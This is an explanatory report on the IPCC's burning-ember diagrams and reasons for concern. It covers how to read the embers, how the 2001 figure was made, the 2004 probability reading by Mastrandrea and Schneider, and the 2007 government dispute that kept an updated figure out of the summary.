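# The IPCC's Reasons for Concern and Burning-Ember Diagrams: Expert Risk Judgment in Colours, 2001 to 2026

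## How to read a burning-ember diagram

A burning-ember diagram is a row of upright bars whose colour deepens with height, from white through yellow and red to purple. Each bar represents one kind of climate risk. Height represents the amount of warming, and the colour at each height shows how serious a group of scientists judged the risk to be at that level. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published the first of these diagrams in 2001, and their colours gave them their nickname. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, collected every ember up to the Sixth Assessment Report and found that almost 90% of them date from that report's cycle, which began producing embers in 2018. The format was devised for five broad concerns and now covers subjects as narrow as Arctic sea birds and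 deep-sea vents.

The bars show judgments, though they look a bit like thermometers and are easy to mistake for measurements. So it helps to know who makes those judgments.

### Authors, reviewers and governments

Governments founded the IPCC in 1988 under two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. The panel reviews published research on climate change and summarises the findings for governments, but does no research of its own. Working Group I deals with the physical climate and Working Group III with cutting emissions. The reasons for concern are part of the work of Working Group II, which assesses how warming affects ecosystems and societies, how vulnerable they are and how far they can adapt.

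Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists to write the chapters, and the IPCC's elected bureau chooses among them. Outside experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments. The drafts are long. The second draft of one chapter in the IPCC's *SR Ocean and Cryosphere* (2019), a special report on the oceans and the frozen parts of the world, ran to 224 pages and was marked "Do Not Cite, Quote or Distribute".

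Governments have their strongest say over the Summary for Policymakers, the short document at the front of the report. Their delegates approve it line by line, by consensus, in a plenary session. The authors attend and can object when new wording no longer matches the underlying chapter. Governments accept the chapters without rewriting them. The scientists therefore decide where an ember's colours go, but governments must agree to the figure and its caption before either can appear in the summary.

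### What counts as "dangerous"

Article 2 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in 1992, sets the goal of holding greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (anthropogenic means human-made). It also says that ecosystems should have time to adapt naturally, food production should be safe and economic development should be able to continue. The article gives no temperature or concentration, and the convention does not define "dangerous". The diagrams grew out of this gap.

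Research alone can't fill that gap. Scientists can estimate at what warming a reef bleaches or how many more people a flood would reach, but whether the loss is dangerous also depends on how much loss people are prepared to accept and on whose loss it is. For example, the *Summary for Policymakers* of Working Group II's 2022 report, by Pörtner, Roberts and colleagues, finds that climate change has slowed the growth of farm productivity over the past 50 years, with the damage mainly in middle and low latitudes and some gains in high ones. A global harvest total offsets part of the tropical losses with northern gains, and agronomists can't say whether that is fair. In 2001, as Marbaix and colleagues recall, the IPCC warned that such totals "treat gains for some as cancelling out losses for others" and called the weighting "necessarily subjective".

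The IPCC sorts climate risks into five reasons for concern and shows how each grows with warming. It has never named a dangerous temperature and leaves that judgment to governments. The first category, unique and threatened systems, covers things that can exist only within narrow climatic limits, such as coral reefs. The second is extreme weather events, such as heatwaves. The third, distribution of impacts, concerns who is harmed. Pörtner and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2020, deaths from floods, droughts and storms were 15 times higher in highly vulnerable regions than in regions with very low vulnerability. The fourth, global aggregate impacts, totals the harm worldwide in a single measure, such as money. The fifth, large-scale singular events, covers big, abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes, such as the disintegration of an ice sheet. The categories overlap, so a single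 flood in a poor river delta could count towards three of them.

Within each category, risk arises from the combination of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the physical event or trend, such as a marine heatwave. Exposure is the presence of something the hazard could affect, such as a reef. Vulnerability is how easily that thing is harmed, which for a reef may depend on how polluted the water already is.

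An ember's axis shows only the hazard, usually with temperature standing in for all the changes that come with it. Each ember therefore also depends on assumptions about the other factors that affect risk, and the 2022 embers for the five reasons for concern are based on an assumption of little or no adaptation. Up to 2040, according to Pörtner and colleagues, climate risks depend more on how vulnerability and exposure change than on the differences in hazard between high and low emissions, so the axis leaves out much of what could raise or lower a risk over that period.

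### The ember for warm-water corals

The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming gives warm-water corals their own bar in *Figure 3.18*, beside bars for other ocean risks. According to the figure's notes, the bar is based mainly on an expert judgment that Gattuso and colleagues published in 2015, which the 2018 chapter updated with further input from reviewers.

Reading the diagram starts with the axis, which is easy to misread here. The coral bar is plotted against average sea-surface warming since pre-industrial times, whereas most embers use global warming, which includes land. The sea surface warms less than the world as a whole, so a given temperature on the coral axis corresponds to a higher level of global warming. In 2019 the IPCC set a conversion factor of 1.44, so one degree of sea-surface warming corresponds to 1.44 degrees of global warming. Marbaix and colleagues keep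 that factor but note that observations over the 20th century suggest about 1.25 and that models could support values up to roughly 1.5.

The difference is large enough to mislead. *Considerations for determining warm-water coral reef tipping points*, a survey of how much warming reefs can tolerate, quotes the 2018 report as projecting a very high risk for reefs at 1.2 °C. That figure almost certainly refers to sea-surface warming, but a reader who took it for global warming would conclude that the world had already passed that level. Multiplied by 1.44, it comes to about 1.7 °C of global warming, which is consistent with Marbaix and colleagues, who place warm-water corals at roughly high risk at 1.5 °C of global warming and at very high risk at 2 °C. Using the factor of 1.25 instead would give 1.5 °C.

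The zero point also differs between diagrams. Current embers show warming above pre-industrial temperatures, for which the IPCC uses the 1850–1900 average. The 2001 diagram showed warming since 1990, when the world had already warmed by about 0.6 °C.

White means undetectable risk, where scientists cannot detect an impact and attribute it to climate change. Yellow means moderate risk, where they can. Red is high risk, with severe and widespread impacts, and purple is very high risk, where severe impacts are also persistent or hard to reverse and leave little room to adapt. The IPCC took years to settle the exact criteria. Because purple is the top of the scale, corals at very high risk at 2 °C would have the same colour at 4 °C, even though "risks obviously get worse with further global warming" (caption to the IPCC's *Figure 11.6*, a set of embers for Australia and New Zealand).

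A transition is the part of the bar where one solid colour gradually changes into the next. It has a start and an end, and for some embers the experts also estimated a midpoint, where the colour has changed by half. *Climate change risks illustrated by the IPCC "burning embers"* (2024), the dataset that accompanies the work of Marbaix and colleagues, contains the numbers needed to redraw every ember from 2001 to 2022.

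In the 2022 ember for unique and threatened systems, the category that includes coral reefs, the transition from high to very high risk starts at 1.2 °C of global warming, where the bar is still plain red. It reaches its midpoint, halfway to purple, at 1.5 °C and ends at 2.0 °C, where the bar is fully purple. The transition has a high confidence rating. Its first half spans 0.3 °C and its second half 0.5 °C, so the colour changes faster at first. The older coral bar is still roughly red at 1.5 °C, so most of its change to purple must come after that point, and it shows slightly lower risk there than the newer bar for the whole category.

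Pörtner and colleagues call the midpoint a median. It marks where half of the colour change on the diagram has happened, not the temperature at which reefs have an even chance of dying.

The last element is the confidence rating. Each of the coral bar's three transitions (white to yellow, yellow to red, red to purple) has a letter for low, medium, high or very high confidence. The rating depends on how much evidence the experts had for placing the transition there and how well that evidence agreed.

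The experts who scored the ocean risks did not consider genetic adaptation, acclimatisation or human efforts to reduce the harm. They also did not try to separate the effect of warming from that of acidification, the change in seawater chemistry as it takes up carbon dioxide. When the IPCC reprinted the coral bar in 2019 as part of *Figure 5.16*, the caption added that the bar is based on global models, and that observations on reefs show a more complex situation in which confidence may differ by region. Risk differs by region too. In 2022, when the IPCC's figure for present warming was 1.09 °C, the Australasian authors already rated their own coral reefs at very high risk.

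Each bar reflects the evidence available when it was drawn. The 2018 diagram marks 2006–2015 as the most recent decade. Warming has since reached about 1.4 °C, according to the Daily Sabah news report *Coral reefs face collapse as climate heats up, scientists warn*, which draws on AFP. The University of Exeter (2025) judges that functional reefs will survive at meaningful scale only if warming falls back below 1.2 °C. Experts who accepted that would presumably turn the coral bar purple well before 2 °C.

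### Risk level, confidence and likelihood

Some of the confusion around embers arises because the IPCC uses "high" and "very high" for both risk and confidence, sometimes in the same sentence. Its 2022 summary rates the near-term risk of biodiversity loss in warm-water coral reefs as high to very high, with very high confidence. The risk rating describes how bad things get for the reefs, while the confidence rating describes how solid the evidence for that judgment is.

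Likelihood is a third measure with its own scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Confidence levels don't correspond to percentages. Confidence can be higher when a transition is given a wider temperature range, because the true turning point is more likely to fall inside it. Marbaix and colleagues point out that the 2022 assessment gave two ranges for the same transition in global aggregate impacts, with higher confidence in the wider one. Low confidence may only mean that few researchers have studied what happens at 4 °C, so it doesn't imply that the risk is low.

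Likelihood is one of the criteria IPCC authors weigh when they judge a risk, along with the size of the damage, its timing and the ability to respond. A risk can qualify as high by scoring high on one or more of these criteria, so a near-certain loss and a less probable but much larger one could both be coloured red. Readers therefore can't work out the probability of harm from the colour, or from a statement such as "warm-water corals are at high risk at 1.5 °C".

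The percentages usually quoted for corals are shares of the world's reefs that would be lost, not probabilities. Daily Sabah reports an IPCC projection that 70 to 90% of coral reefs would perish at 1.5 °C of warming and 99% at 2 °C. The 70% figure, for example, doesn't mean a 70% chance of losing every reef. The projection does make the colour more concrete by giving some idea of what "severe and widespread" means for corals.

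The statement also leaves open whether the world will reach 1.5 °C. An ember shows the level of risk if warming reaches a given temperature. Working Group I assesses the chance of reaching it, which depends on emissions and on how the climate responds to them. The group put the likelihood of global warming reaching or exceeding 1.5 °C between 2021 and 2040 at more than 50%, even with very low emissions. This figure can't be combined with the ember to give an overall chance of disaster for corals, because the ember gives only a colour, red, and not a probability of disaster at 1.5 °C.

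## 2001: the first diagram

### The traffic lights of 1990

Climate researchers graded warming in colours a decade before the first burning-ember diagram appeared. In April 1990 the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a forerunner of the IPCC, held a three-day workshop in Rotterdam. The participants reviewed draft papers, reached consensus on indicators and targets for climate change, and wrote the executive summary before they left. Rijsberman and Swart (1990) published the results that December in *Targets and indicators of climatic change*, which the Stockholm Environment Institute now calls the key source of the 2 °C limit in international climate policy. They acknowledged that the science was uncertain, but saw this as a reason to revise the targets periodically, not to delay action.

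Their report presented the targets as a traffic light, as did a paper that Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart prepared for the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva the same year. *The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012), a history of the burning-ember diagram based on interviews with 11 scientists who worked on it, describes three solid blocks of colour, with green below 1 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, amber from 1 °C to 2 °C, and red from 2 °C. Vellinga and Swart wanted governments to aim for green and keep warming well below the red range, which also meant keeping sea-level rise well below 50 cm.

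Vellinga and Swart had used their traffic lights to openly recommend a limit, which the IPCC could not do because it informs policy without prescribing it. *Vulnerability to Climate Change and Reasons for Concern* (Smith, Schellnhuber and colleagues, 2001), chapter 19 of Working Group II's part of the Third Assessment Report, took up Article 2 but left readers to judge what was dangerous, using the reasons for concern singly or together. Mahony and Hulme nevertheless found that the traffic lights directly influenced the embers, and that an early proposal for the chapter's figure ran from green to red.

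### Why one measure was not enough

The chapter had 24 authors, a mix of physical, biological and social scientists. *Burning Embers*, a 2020 review of the method's history by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, reports that the team concluded from its debates that no single measure could capture all the risks relevant to Article 2. Some risks were expressed as economic losses, others as numbers of people in harm's way or damage to ecosystems.

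The chapter's findings show the limits of money as a common scale. For warming of up to about 2 °C, Smith and colleagues expected the effects on market sectors to add up to plus or minus a few percent of world GDP. They also judged that small to medium warming would leave most people worse off. Both can be true because losses in poor countries are small in dollars even when they affect a great many people. Losses without a market price, such as the death of a reef, were harder to add up, and Smith and colleagues had only low confidence that the worldwide total of these losses would be negative. Counting people instead of dollars would give more weight to losses in poor countries, but it would not help measure the loss of a reef.

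Early drafts had three categories, then called "lines of evidence": unique and threatened systems, global aggregate impacts and large-scale singular events. *Epistemic geographies of climate change* (Mahony, 2013) reproduces a figure from the draft sent to expert reviewers, with a single threshold of harm running across all the lines of evidence. The team later added two categories and gave each category its own thresholds.

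One added category was the distribution of impacts. Smith and colleagues had medium confidence that a small amount of warming would bring net losses to market sectors in many developing countries and net gains in many developed ones. A large country with failing harvests would not fit the category of unique and threatened systems, which covers small island states and indigenous communities, because it is neither unique nor confined to a narrow climatic niche. Without a category for distribution, its losses would only have reduced the global total.

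The other was extreme weather events. Most impact studies at the time used scenarios in which only average conditions changed, so they largely missed the extra damage from floods, droughts and storms. The category of singular events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, doesn't cover that damage either. A flood is local and can recur every few years, and the harm rises steeply once the water exceeds the design limit of a dike or drain.

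The diagram had no bar for observed changes, although the evidence for them was substantial. Researchers had linked trends in regional climate to changes in about 100 physical processes and about 450 species or biological communities. More than 90% of the documented changes were consistent with how such systems are known to respond to climate. Smith and colleagues used these observations to help judge all five categories, since they were evidence on whether the harms in any of them had already begun.

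They also refused to rank the five reasons or combine them into one rating, because they doubted that a combined rating could be meaningful or credible. Readers who want a single temperature limit from the diagram therefore have to decide for themselves how to weigh a reef against a percentage point of GDP.

### The evidence behind each bar

The chapter's written findings use three broad bands of warming: small (up to about 2 °C), medium (about 2 to 3 °C) and large (more than about 3 °C). Zommers and colleagues give the medium band as 2 to 4 °C, which would overlap with the large band, so this report uses the chapter's figures.

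Two of the concerns already applied at small warming. Smith and colleagues had medium confidence that small warming would affect several unique and threatened systems, with corals bleaching and glaciers retreating, and they expected higher temperatures to affect more systems. They had high confidence that even small warming would make many kinds of extreme event more frequent and more severe.

The distribution of impacts changed with the warming band. Many developed countries could expect gains from small warming, but these would shrink in the medium and large bands and eventually turn into losses, while existing losses would deepen. Confidence in this finding was high, and higher than in the finding about who would gain and lose at first. Aggregate impacts became clearly negative at higher levels of warming, since most studies found net damage worldwide only beyond medium warming.

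The evidence was thinnest for large-scale singular events, such as a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet or a shutdown of the North Atlantic thermohaline circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water northwards. Smith and colleagues had low to medium confidence that rapid, large warming would push the climate past the thresholds for such events. They added that the damage might come decades to millennia after its cause, and that few researchers had studied how it would affect nature or society.

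These findings leave out the cost of cutting emissions, so the bars can't show whether avoiding a given risk is worth the price. The IPCC took adaptation into account only where the cited studies had done so, and noted that it could in many cases push the onset of harm to higher temperatures.

### How the authors placed the colours

The findings in the text give a rough order in which the bars should change colour. But the diagram has to show yellow beginning at a particular temperature, and a statement such as "net damages beyond a medium temperature increase" doesn't specify one.

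IPCC authors conceived the diagram in a meeting room in Potsdam. According to Mahony and Hulme, individual members of the writing team then spent months assessing the literature for each category. Studies of impacts were sparse, so the team had to use personal judgment to choose the temperatures at which the colours changed. They discussed these choices at lead-author meetings, settled them by consensus and revised them after rounds of expert and government review. Zommers and colleagues state that the team did not follow a systematic procedure or document what it did.

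An environmental economist on the team similarly told Mahony that no algorithm calculated the numbers, and that the authors looked at the evidence and then used value judgments. In the chapter, though, the authors had left value judgments to the reader, by which they meant deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They did leave that question open, but colouring the bleaching of some reefs yellow and wider losses red also meant deciding how much each loss matters. In 2001 they had only a short verbal key to guide that decision.

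Most of what is known about the process comes from people who took part in it. Mahony and Hulme held their interviews in 2011, about a decade later, and several people who co-wrote Zommers's review had worked on IPCC assessments themselves. Mahony also used archived drafts and review comments, which show how the figure changed between versions but are a poor substitute for a record of how the authors made their judgments. An outsider can't reconstruct how far apart the authors were at the start, who gave way, or which study led them to place a boundary where they did. Another team with the same literature might well have put the colours in different places, and nobody tested whether it would.

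### White, yellow and red

The authors dropped green because people took it to mean that there was no risk, which they neither believed nor wanted to convey. One of them also told Mahony that green looked less pleasing. They replaced it with white, which the chapter's key defined as "no or virtually neutral impact or risk", close to the meaning they had wanted to avoid. The change was mostly one of tone, since white, unlike green, doesn't suggest permission to proceed.

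White also referred only to risks from human-made climate change. Mahony and Hulme point out that the bar for extreme weather is white at some level below 1990 temperatures, although storms and droughts killed people long before then. Yellow stood for negative impacts on some systems, or low risks, and red for impacts that were more widespread or greater in magnitude. These definitions were looser than the present ones, and the diagram had no purple.

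The colours shade into each other because the authors did not want readers to see a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe. The economist told Mahony that they couldn't say "1.9 degrees good, 2.1 degrees bad". In the chapter, Smith and colleagues asked readers to take the temperatures as "approximate indications of impacts, not as absolute thresholds".

The blur combines uncertainty from several sources, which Zommers and colleagues list as the projections of warming, future changes in adaptation and vulnerability, the nature of the impact studies and the expert judgment. A wide band of orange might mean that the harm grows gradually, that the evidence was thin or that the authors disagreed, and a reader cannot tell which. The chapter's text included confidence ratings for its findings, but the bars had none.

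Mahony and Hulme learned from an interview that the authors also chose the order of the bars for its appearance. The chapter lists extreme weather fourth among the reasons for concern, but the diagram puts it second. The authors found this arrangement the most appealing, with the start of the yellow climbing diagonally from the second bar to the fifth. Mahony and Hulme found no scientific reason for the order, so a bar's position does not indicate its importance.

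In chapter 19 the figure had horizontal bars and, like every other diagram in the body of the report, was in shades of grey. The Summary for Policymakers had a coloured version with upright bars beside a graph of projected warming up to 2100, so a reader could follow an emissions scenario to a temperature and then look across to the colours. The diagram's creators coined its nickname.

### Why temperature became the axis

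Smith and colleagues considered five kinds of indicator for the axis: greenhouse gas emissions, the concentration of those gases in the air, global temperature and sea level, regional climate, and the frequency or intensity of extreme events. Concentration best matched the wording of Article 2, but most impact studies started from a change in temperature or rainfall and stopped at 2100, whereas concentrations in most published scenarios levelled off only after that. Regional climate and extremes are closer to the harm people experience, but harder to trace back to a given amount of greenhouse gas. Smith and colleagues chose global mean temperature as a compromise because they could connect it to the impact studies and, less closely, to concentrations.

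They tested how closely carbon dioxide concentration determines temperature. Using simple climate models, they combined six emissions scenarios with three values (1.5, 2.5 and 4.5 °C) for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They plotted the results at five-year steps from 1990 to 2100, which gave 396 points. At a carbon dioxide concentration of 550 parts per million, warming since 1990 ranged from 1 to 3 °C, and warming would continue even if the concentration then stayed level. A government that picked a temperature from the diagram would still face a wide range of possible concentration targets. The starting year also varied, with the chapter's summary measuring warming from 1900 and the diagram measuring it from 1990.

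The most serious omission is probably the rate of warming. Smith and colleagues had no doubt that 3 °C of warming in 50 years could be far worse than 3 °C in 100 or 200, but the diagram shows all three at the same height on the bar. Article 2 calls for a pace that lets ecosystems adapt naturally, and the 1990 traffic lights had graded rates of warming and sea-level rise. Smith and colleagues left rates out because most impact studies had compared one stable climate with another, so there was little evidence about the effects of different rates.

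The axis also shows only a global average. With the same 2 °C of global warming, a region could become much wetter or much drier, and Smith and colleagues thought this would probably matter far more to the people there than the change in mean temperature. Sea level is another difficulty because it keeps rising long after the warming that caused it.

The diagram also leaves out dates. In the scenarios Smith and colleagues used, the world reaches 550 parts per million at various times from about 2050 onwards, and the studies behind the bars had a given warming occurring in different years. A society that has until the end of the century to prepare for 2 °C may be richer and better protected than one that reaches it by 2050, or may have more people living on exposed coasts. Most of the studies had not properly considered such changes in population, wealth and technology, and Smith and colleagues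 had to place results for the same warming at the same point on the bar, whatever the year.

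## 2004–2009: a probability reading, and a report without the figure

The colours in the 2001 diagram had no probabilities attached. In *Probabilistic Integrated Assessment of "Dangerous" Climate Change*, published in *Science* in 2004, Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider of Stanford University used them to estimate the probability that warming would become dangerous. They found that climate policy could cut this probability from about 45% to almost zero.

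Mastrandrea and Schneider had read the colours more exactly than the 2001 authors intended. Schneider also helped to lead the chapter that reassessed the reasons for concern for the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report in 2007. The reassessment appeared only in words, after several governments objected to an updated diagram because they thought even the blurred version overstated what was known.

### From five bars to one probability

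Mastrandrea and Schneider took the temperature at which each of the five bars turns red as a threshold. In *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005) explain that each threshold crossed adds 20 percentage points to the probability that warming has become dangerous for the world as a whole. The result is a cumulative distribution that reaches 100% once all five bars are red. Its median is 2.85 °C, and 90% of the probability lies between 1.45 and 4.65 °C. These figures are relative to temperatures around the year 2000, so the median is roughly 3.5 °C above pre-industrial levels.

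The other half of the calculation is how much the world will warm. According to Mahony and Hulme, Mastrandrea and Schneider varied climate sensitivity, the economic damage that warming causes, and the discount rate, which sets how much future costs count relative to present ones. Changing these values changes the amount of warming, partly because it changes how much policy looks worthwhile. Mastrandrea and Schneider then compared this spread of possible warming with the curve for danger.

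As a made-up example of how the two halves fit together, suppose the bars turn red at 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5 °C, and a climate model gives the chances of warming shown in the last two columns.

| Warming | Bars already red | Probability of danger | Chance of this warming without policy | Chance with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 °C | 0 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 1.7 °C | 1 | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 2.5 °C | 2 | 40% | 40% | 10% |
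| 3.5 °C | 3 | 60% | 30% | 0% |

The overall probability of danger is 40% without policy and 10% with it. Each figure is calculated by multiplying the probability of danger in each row by the chance of that much warming, then adding up the rows.

### What the percentage measures

The 40% can also be calculated from the average number of bars that turn red. Without policy, the average in this example is two bars out of five, or 40%. With policy, it falls to half a bar, or 10%. So the method calculates the expected share of bars that turn red. That share is a fair summary of the diagram, but it equals the probability of crossing into danger only if there is a single dangerous temperature and each of the five bars is equally likely to mark it. The 2001 authors did not claim that either condition holds.

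The five bars are about different kinds of harm. Most of the spread between 1.45 and 4.65 °C comes from those differences and would probably remain after any amount of research. Even if scientists learned the exact temperatures at which reefs die and the world economy starts to lose, the two could still be several degrees apart. If five experts instead each estimated the temperature at which one particular ice sheet will collapse, their estimates would differ because they were unsure about a single fact, and better research should bring them closer together.

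The result also depends on how many categories there are. The 2001 chapter started with three and later added extreme weather and the distribution of impacts. In the made-up example, suppose those two are the bars that turn red at 2 and 3 °C. At 3.5 °C of warming, three of the five bars are red and the probability of danger is 60%. With only the original three categories, one of the three bars is red at the same warming and the probability is 33%. In 2010 the economist Gary Yohe published a version of the diagram for the United States with an extra bar for national security, which would have changed the probability again.

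Schneider and Mastrandrea defended their approach by reading the colours as an estimate of perceived danger as well as physical damage. As the world warms, more people see a threshold that matters to them crossed, and the global sense of danger grows. On this reading, the curve shows roughly what share of humanity would call a given level of warming dangerous. That is at least a coherent quantity, but nobody had surveyed the world's population to measure it. Using 20% steps amounts to assuming that the five concerns carry equal weight worldwide, and the pair gave no evidence for that.

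Schneider and Mastrandrea called the equally weighted average the "simplest first-order summation" and said it was not their preferred definition of danger. Someone who cares most about one kind of harm could give it all the weight, while someone who sees several risks adding up might choose a limit below the lowest threshold. Their main argument was that any international target has to combine people's values somehow, whether or not the negotiators admit it. For example, small island states had proposed that industrialised countries cut emissions by 20% by 2005, and the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol settled for much less. Schneider and Mastrandrea thought it better to write the weights down in a "traceable account" so that others could change them.

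I think that is a good argument for publishing the weights but a weaker one for calling the result a probability, since a reader who sees "45%" will naturally take it for a forecast.

The 2005 paper also gave separate curves for two of the bars in the average. For unique and threatened systems, which might matter most to a small island state or a conservation biologist, the median threshold was 1.2 °C above 2000 temperatures. For large-scale singular events it was 4.15 °C. These medians mark the change from yellow to orange, while the average used the later change to red, so they aren't directly comparable with it. The width of each curve came from the distance between the start of yellow and the start of orange. This treats the blur as uncertainty about a threshold, although the blur in the 2001 diagram also showed that harm grows gradually.

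The part of the method that deals with the climate is much sounder. The eventual warming at a given concentration of greenhouse gases is the climate sensitivity multiplied by the forcing (the extra heat that the gases trap) at that concentration and divided by the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. At 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts the other greenhouse gases too, the ratio of the two forcings is about 0.85. A sensitivity of 1.5 °C then leads to 1.3 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, and a sensitivity of 4.5 °C to 3.8 °C. Scientists really are uncertain about the true sensitivity, and a probability is a natural way to express that.

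Schneider and Mastrandrea drew values for climate sensitivity from three published distributions and ran a simple climate model with each one. This let them estimate how likely an emissions path was to exceed a given temperature, such as the European Union's limit of 2 °C above pre-industrial levels. For a slow rise to 500 parts per million, the chance of being above that limit was 21% in 2100, 45% in 2200 and 70% once the oceans had finished warming. For a rise to 600 parts per million, the chances were 45%, 78% and 90%. They warned against taking the exact values literally, because the model was so simple.

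The risk depended on the path concentrations took as well as their final level. If concentrations rose to 600 parts per million and then fell back to 500, the chance of being above 2 °C in 2200 was 55%, compared with 45% for the slow rise to 500. With the overshoot, the chance of exceeding 2 °C at some point by 2200 was 77%. To account for duration, the researchers also added up the excess warming over all the years above the limit, measured in "degree years". The median total was nearly three times as high with the overshoot. The 2001 bars had no dates, so they could not show any of this.

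The choice of threshold made an even larger difference. The chance of passing 1.2 °C by 2100 was more than one in two for five of the six paths the pair tested. The chance of passing 4.15 °C was at most one in 20 for all six, even by 2200. Two governments could accept all these calculations and still disagree about whether a path was dangerous if one was worried about islands and the other about ocean currents.

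In 2007 the IPCC's *Scenario and sensitivity analysis of climate targets*, part of the Working Group III report on cutting emissions, cited the 2004 paper among studies that treated climate sensitivity as a key driver. The sharpest published criticism concerns the other half of the method. Mahony and Hulme objected in 2012 that the 2001 authors had blurred their temperatures into shades because they couldn't justify exact points. They also objected that Mastrandrea and Schneider had turned the shades back into points, which came from the diagram rather than the impact studies behind it.

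Mastrandrea and Schneider had justified using those points by calling the red zones a "consensus estimate" of danger, based on the work of dozens of IPCC lead authors. The consensus looks rather thin in light of what the diagram's authors later told Mahony. An early draft had used blue on the bar for aggregate impacts to show that a little warming might bring net economic gains. One economist on the team had published studies suggesting such gains, while other studies, including a prominent one by William Nordhaus, found losses from the start. The team removed the blue. An environmental economist recalled that the bars ended up slightly redder than the authors had agreed, because everyone was tired of arguing and assumed that nobody would take the diagram seriously. Other members thought the colours were extremely conservative. These memories date from a decade later and conflict, but they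 raise doubts about using the diagram in a probability calculation.

### Seven criteria, six of them for scientists

When the IPCC commissioned the next version of the chapter in 2004, it asked the authors to update the reasons for concern and also to identify "key vulnerabilities", the ones most relevant to deciding what is dangerous. Only two of the nineteen authors had worked on the 2001 chapter. The new team wanted explicit grounds for its choices, which the 2001 team had never written down, and Zommers and colleagues list the seven criteria it settled on:

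- the magnitude of the impacts
- their timing
- how persistent they are, and whether anyone can reverse them
- the potential for adaptation
- how the impacts and vulnerabilities fall on different groups
- the likelihood of the impacts, and the authors' confidence in that estimate
- the importance of the system at risk

The authors applied the first six and left the seventh to policymakers. For example, a reef and a harvest might score alike on the first six. Ecologists can estimate how much of the reef will die and how long it would take to grow back, and agronomists can make similar estimates for the harvest, but neither group has any special authority to decide which matters more.

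The six remaining criteria still call for value judgments, though. During the review, for example, the government of Argentina commented that the number of people affected was the best measure of magnitude for Latin America. An economist might prefer to measure it in money, and an ecologist might count species. Each choice makes some harms look larger than others, so choosing a unit of measurement reintroduces part of the question of importance.

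The list also gave no rule for combining the criteria into a colour. Authors had to consider both the size of an impact and whether it was reversible, but they had no set way to compare a huge, reversible impact with a small, permanent one. I still count the list as progress on 2001, because a critic could now ask which criterion had led the authors to a judgment. But it couldn't provide the purely scientific test of danger that some governments wanted.

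### Facts and values in the government review

*Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (Mahony, 2015) traces how the diagram went from the IPCC's authors to governments, journals and campaigners. In a 2014 blog post about the article, *new paper on burning embers*, Mahony notes that people used the diagram to argue both for and against the existence of a global threshold of danger. His doctoral thesis tells the story in detail in a chapter based on the article's manuscript, for which he went through governments' comments on the drafts.

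Sixteen governments sent 274 comments on the 2007 chapter. The United States wrote 39% of them and more than half of the words. One American reviewer complained that the chapter "strays too far from the science into normative policy judgements" and wanted the IPCC to delete it unless the authors substantially rewrote it. The reviewer argued that the authors should describe the vulnerabilities and leave the word "dangerous" to policymakers.

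The authors replied that they had taken care to separate scientific judgments from normative ones, and that the IPCC had instructed them to address Article 2, where the word appears. Two other governments, Finland and China, praised a sentence in the draft explaining that science alone cannot define dangerous interference, and China asked the authors to keep it.

The draft included a graph, with data from Schneider and Mastrandrea, of the chance of exceeding 2 °C above pre-industrial levels under different emissions. It labelled the 2 °C line as the European Union's threshold for danger. Australia objected that the EU's endorsement was a political matter. The authors agreed and renamed the line a "representative threshold of 1.4°C", which is the same temperature measured from a later baseline. Mahony sees this as a way to let scientists and politicians keep using the target while the chapter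 looked free of politics. The new label removed an appeal to the EU's authority, but it also hid the reason for choosing 1.4 °C from readers.

### Brussels, April 2007

The second draft of the chapter still contained the diagram from 2001. Australia suggested pairing it with a new one. The authors answered that they could defend the discussion in the text, but that a new figure would have to wait for the findings of the whole report. Some of them were also reluctant to adopt the 2001 framework wholesale, because the research had grown so much. Later, a small group of American authors with earlier links to the diagram decided over dinner to propose an update. It was too late to put it in the chapter, so they tried to get it into the Summary for Policymakers.

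A summary is supposed to summarise the chapters, and this diagram was in none of them, so delegates who disliked it could object on procedure alone. Some leaders of Working Group II also disliked the approach, and the Brussels meeting to approve the summary lasted only four days.

Mahony reproduces an account of the meeting from the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, which covers UN environmental talks. Germany, Austria and Spain had asked for the diagram, and the authors showed it to a smaller group of delegates. Switzerland called it too vague. Italy supported it because policymakers already knew the 2001 version. The United States asked for time to consider it and suggested moving it to the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of all three working groups. Spain replied that the two documents had different readers. The next day Working Group II agreed to leave the diagram out.

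Schneider remembered a blunter fight, in which the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, all large producers or users of fossil fuels, opposed the figure. Europe, Canada, New Zealand and small island states wanted it included. He told the *New York Times* that the four countries had called it "too much of a judgement", and that their logic was faulty because the 2001 diagram had been a judgment too. He also conceded that some scientists from other countries found the orange gradients too subjective.

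The two accounts don't quite match. The *Bulletin* passage names only Switzerland and the United States as raising difficulties with the figure, which may mean that the other three spoke elsewhere or that Schneider remembered the opposition as more united than it was. He had helped lead the chapter and was hardly neutral. In a related dispute at the same meeting, the United States, with Saudi support, wanted to delete the statement that assessing key vulnerabilities could help governments identify dangerous levels of warming. Russia opposed the deletion, as did Belgium, Austria and the UK. The delegates eventually accepted a British compromise that referred to helping decision makers respond to "the risks of climate change" and did not mention the climate convention.

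Schneider's point about consistency seems right to me, and it applies to 2007 as well as to 2001. The governments approved a written reassessment of the same five concerns, which rested on the same expert judgment as the figure. If that judgment was improper, the text should have been removed too. Schneider's explanation was that words have less power than a colourful chart. The objectors could fairly have answered that the chart's greater power is a reason for caution. Readers take in a red bar faster than the qualifications around it, and the diagram would have appeared in the summary without a chapter figure or a documented method to check it against.

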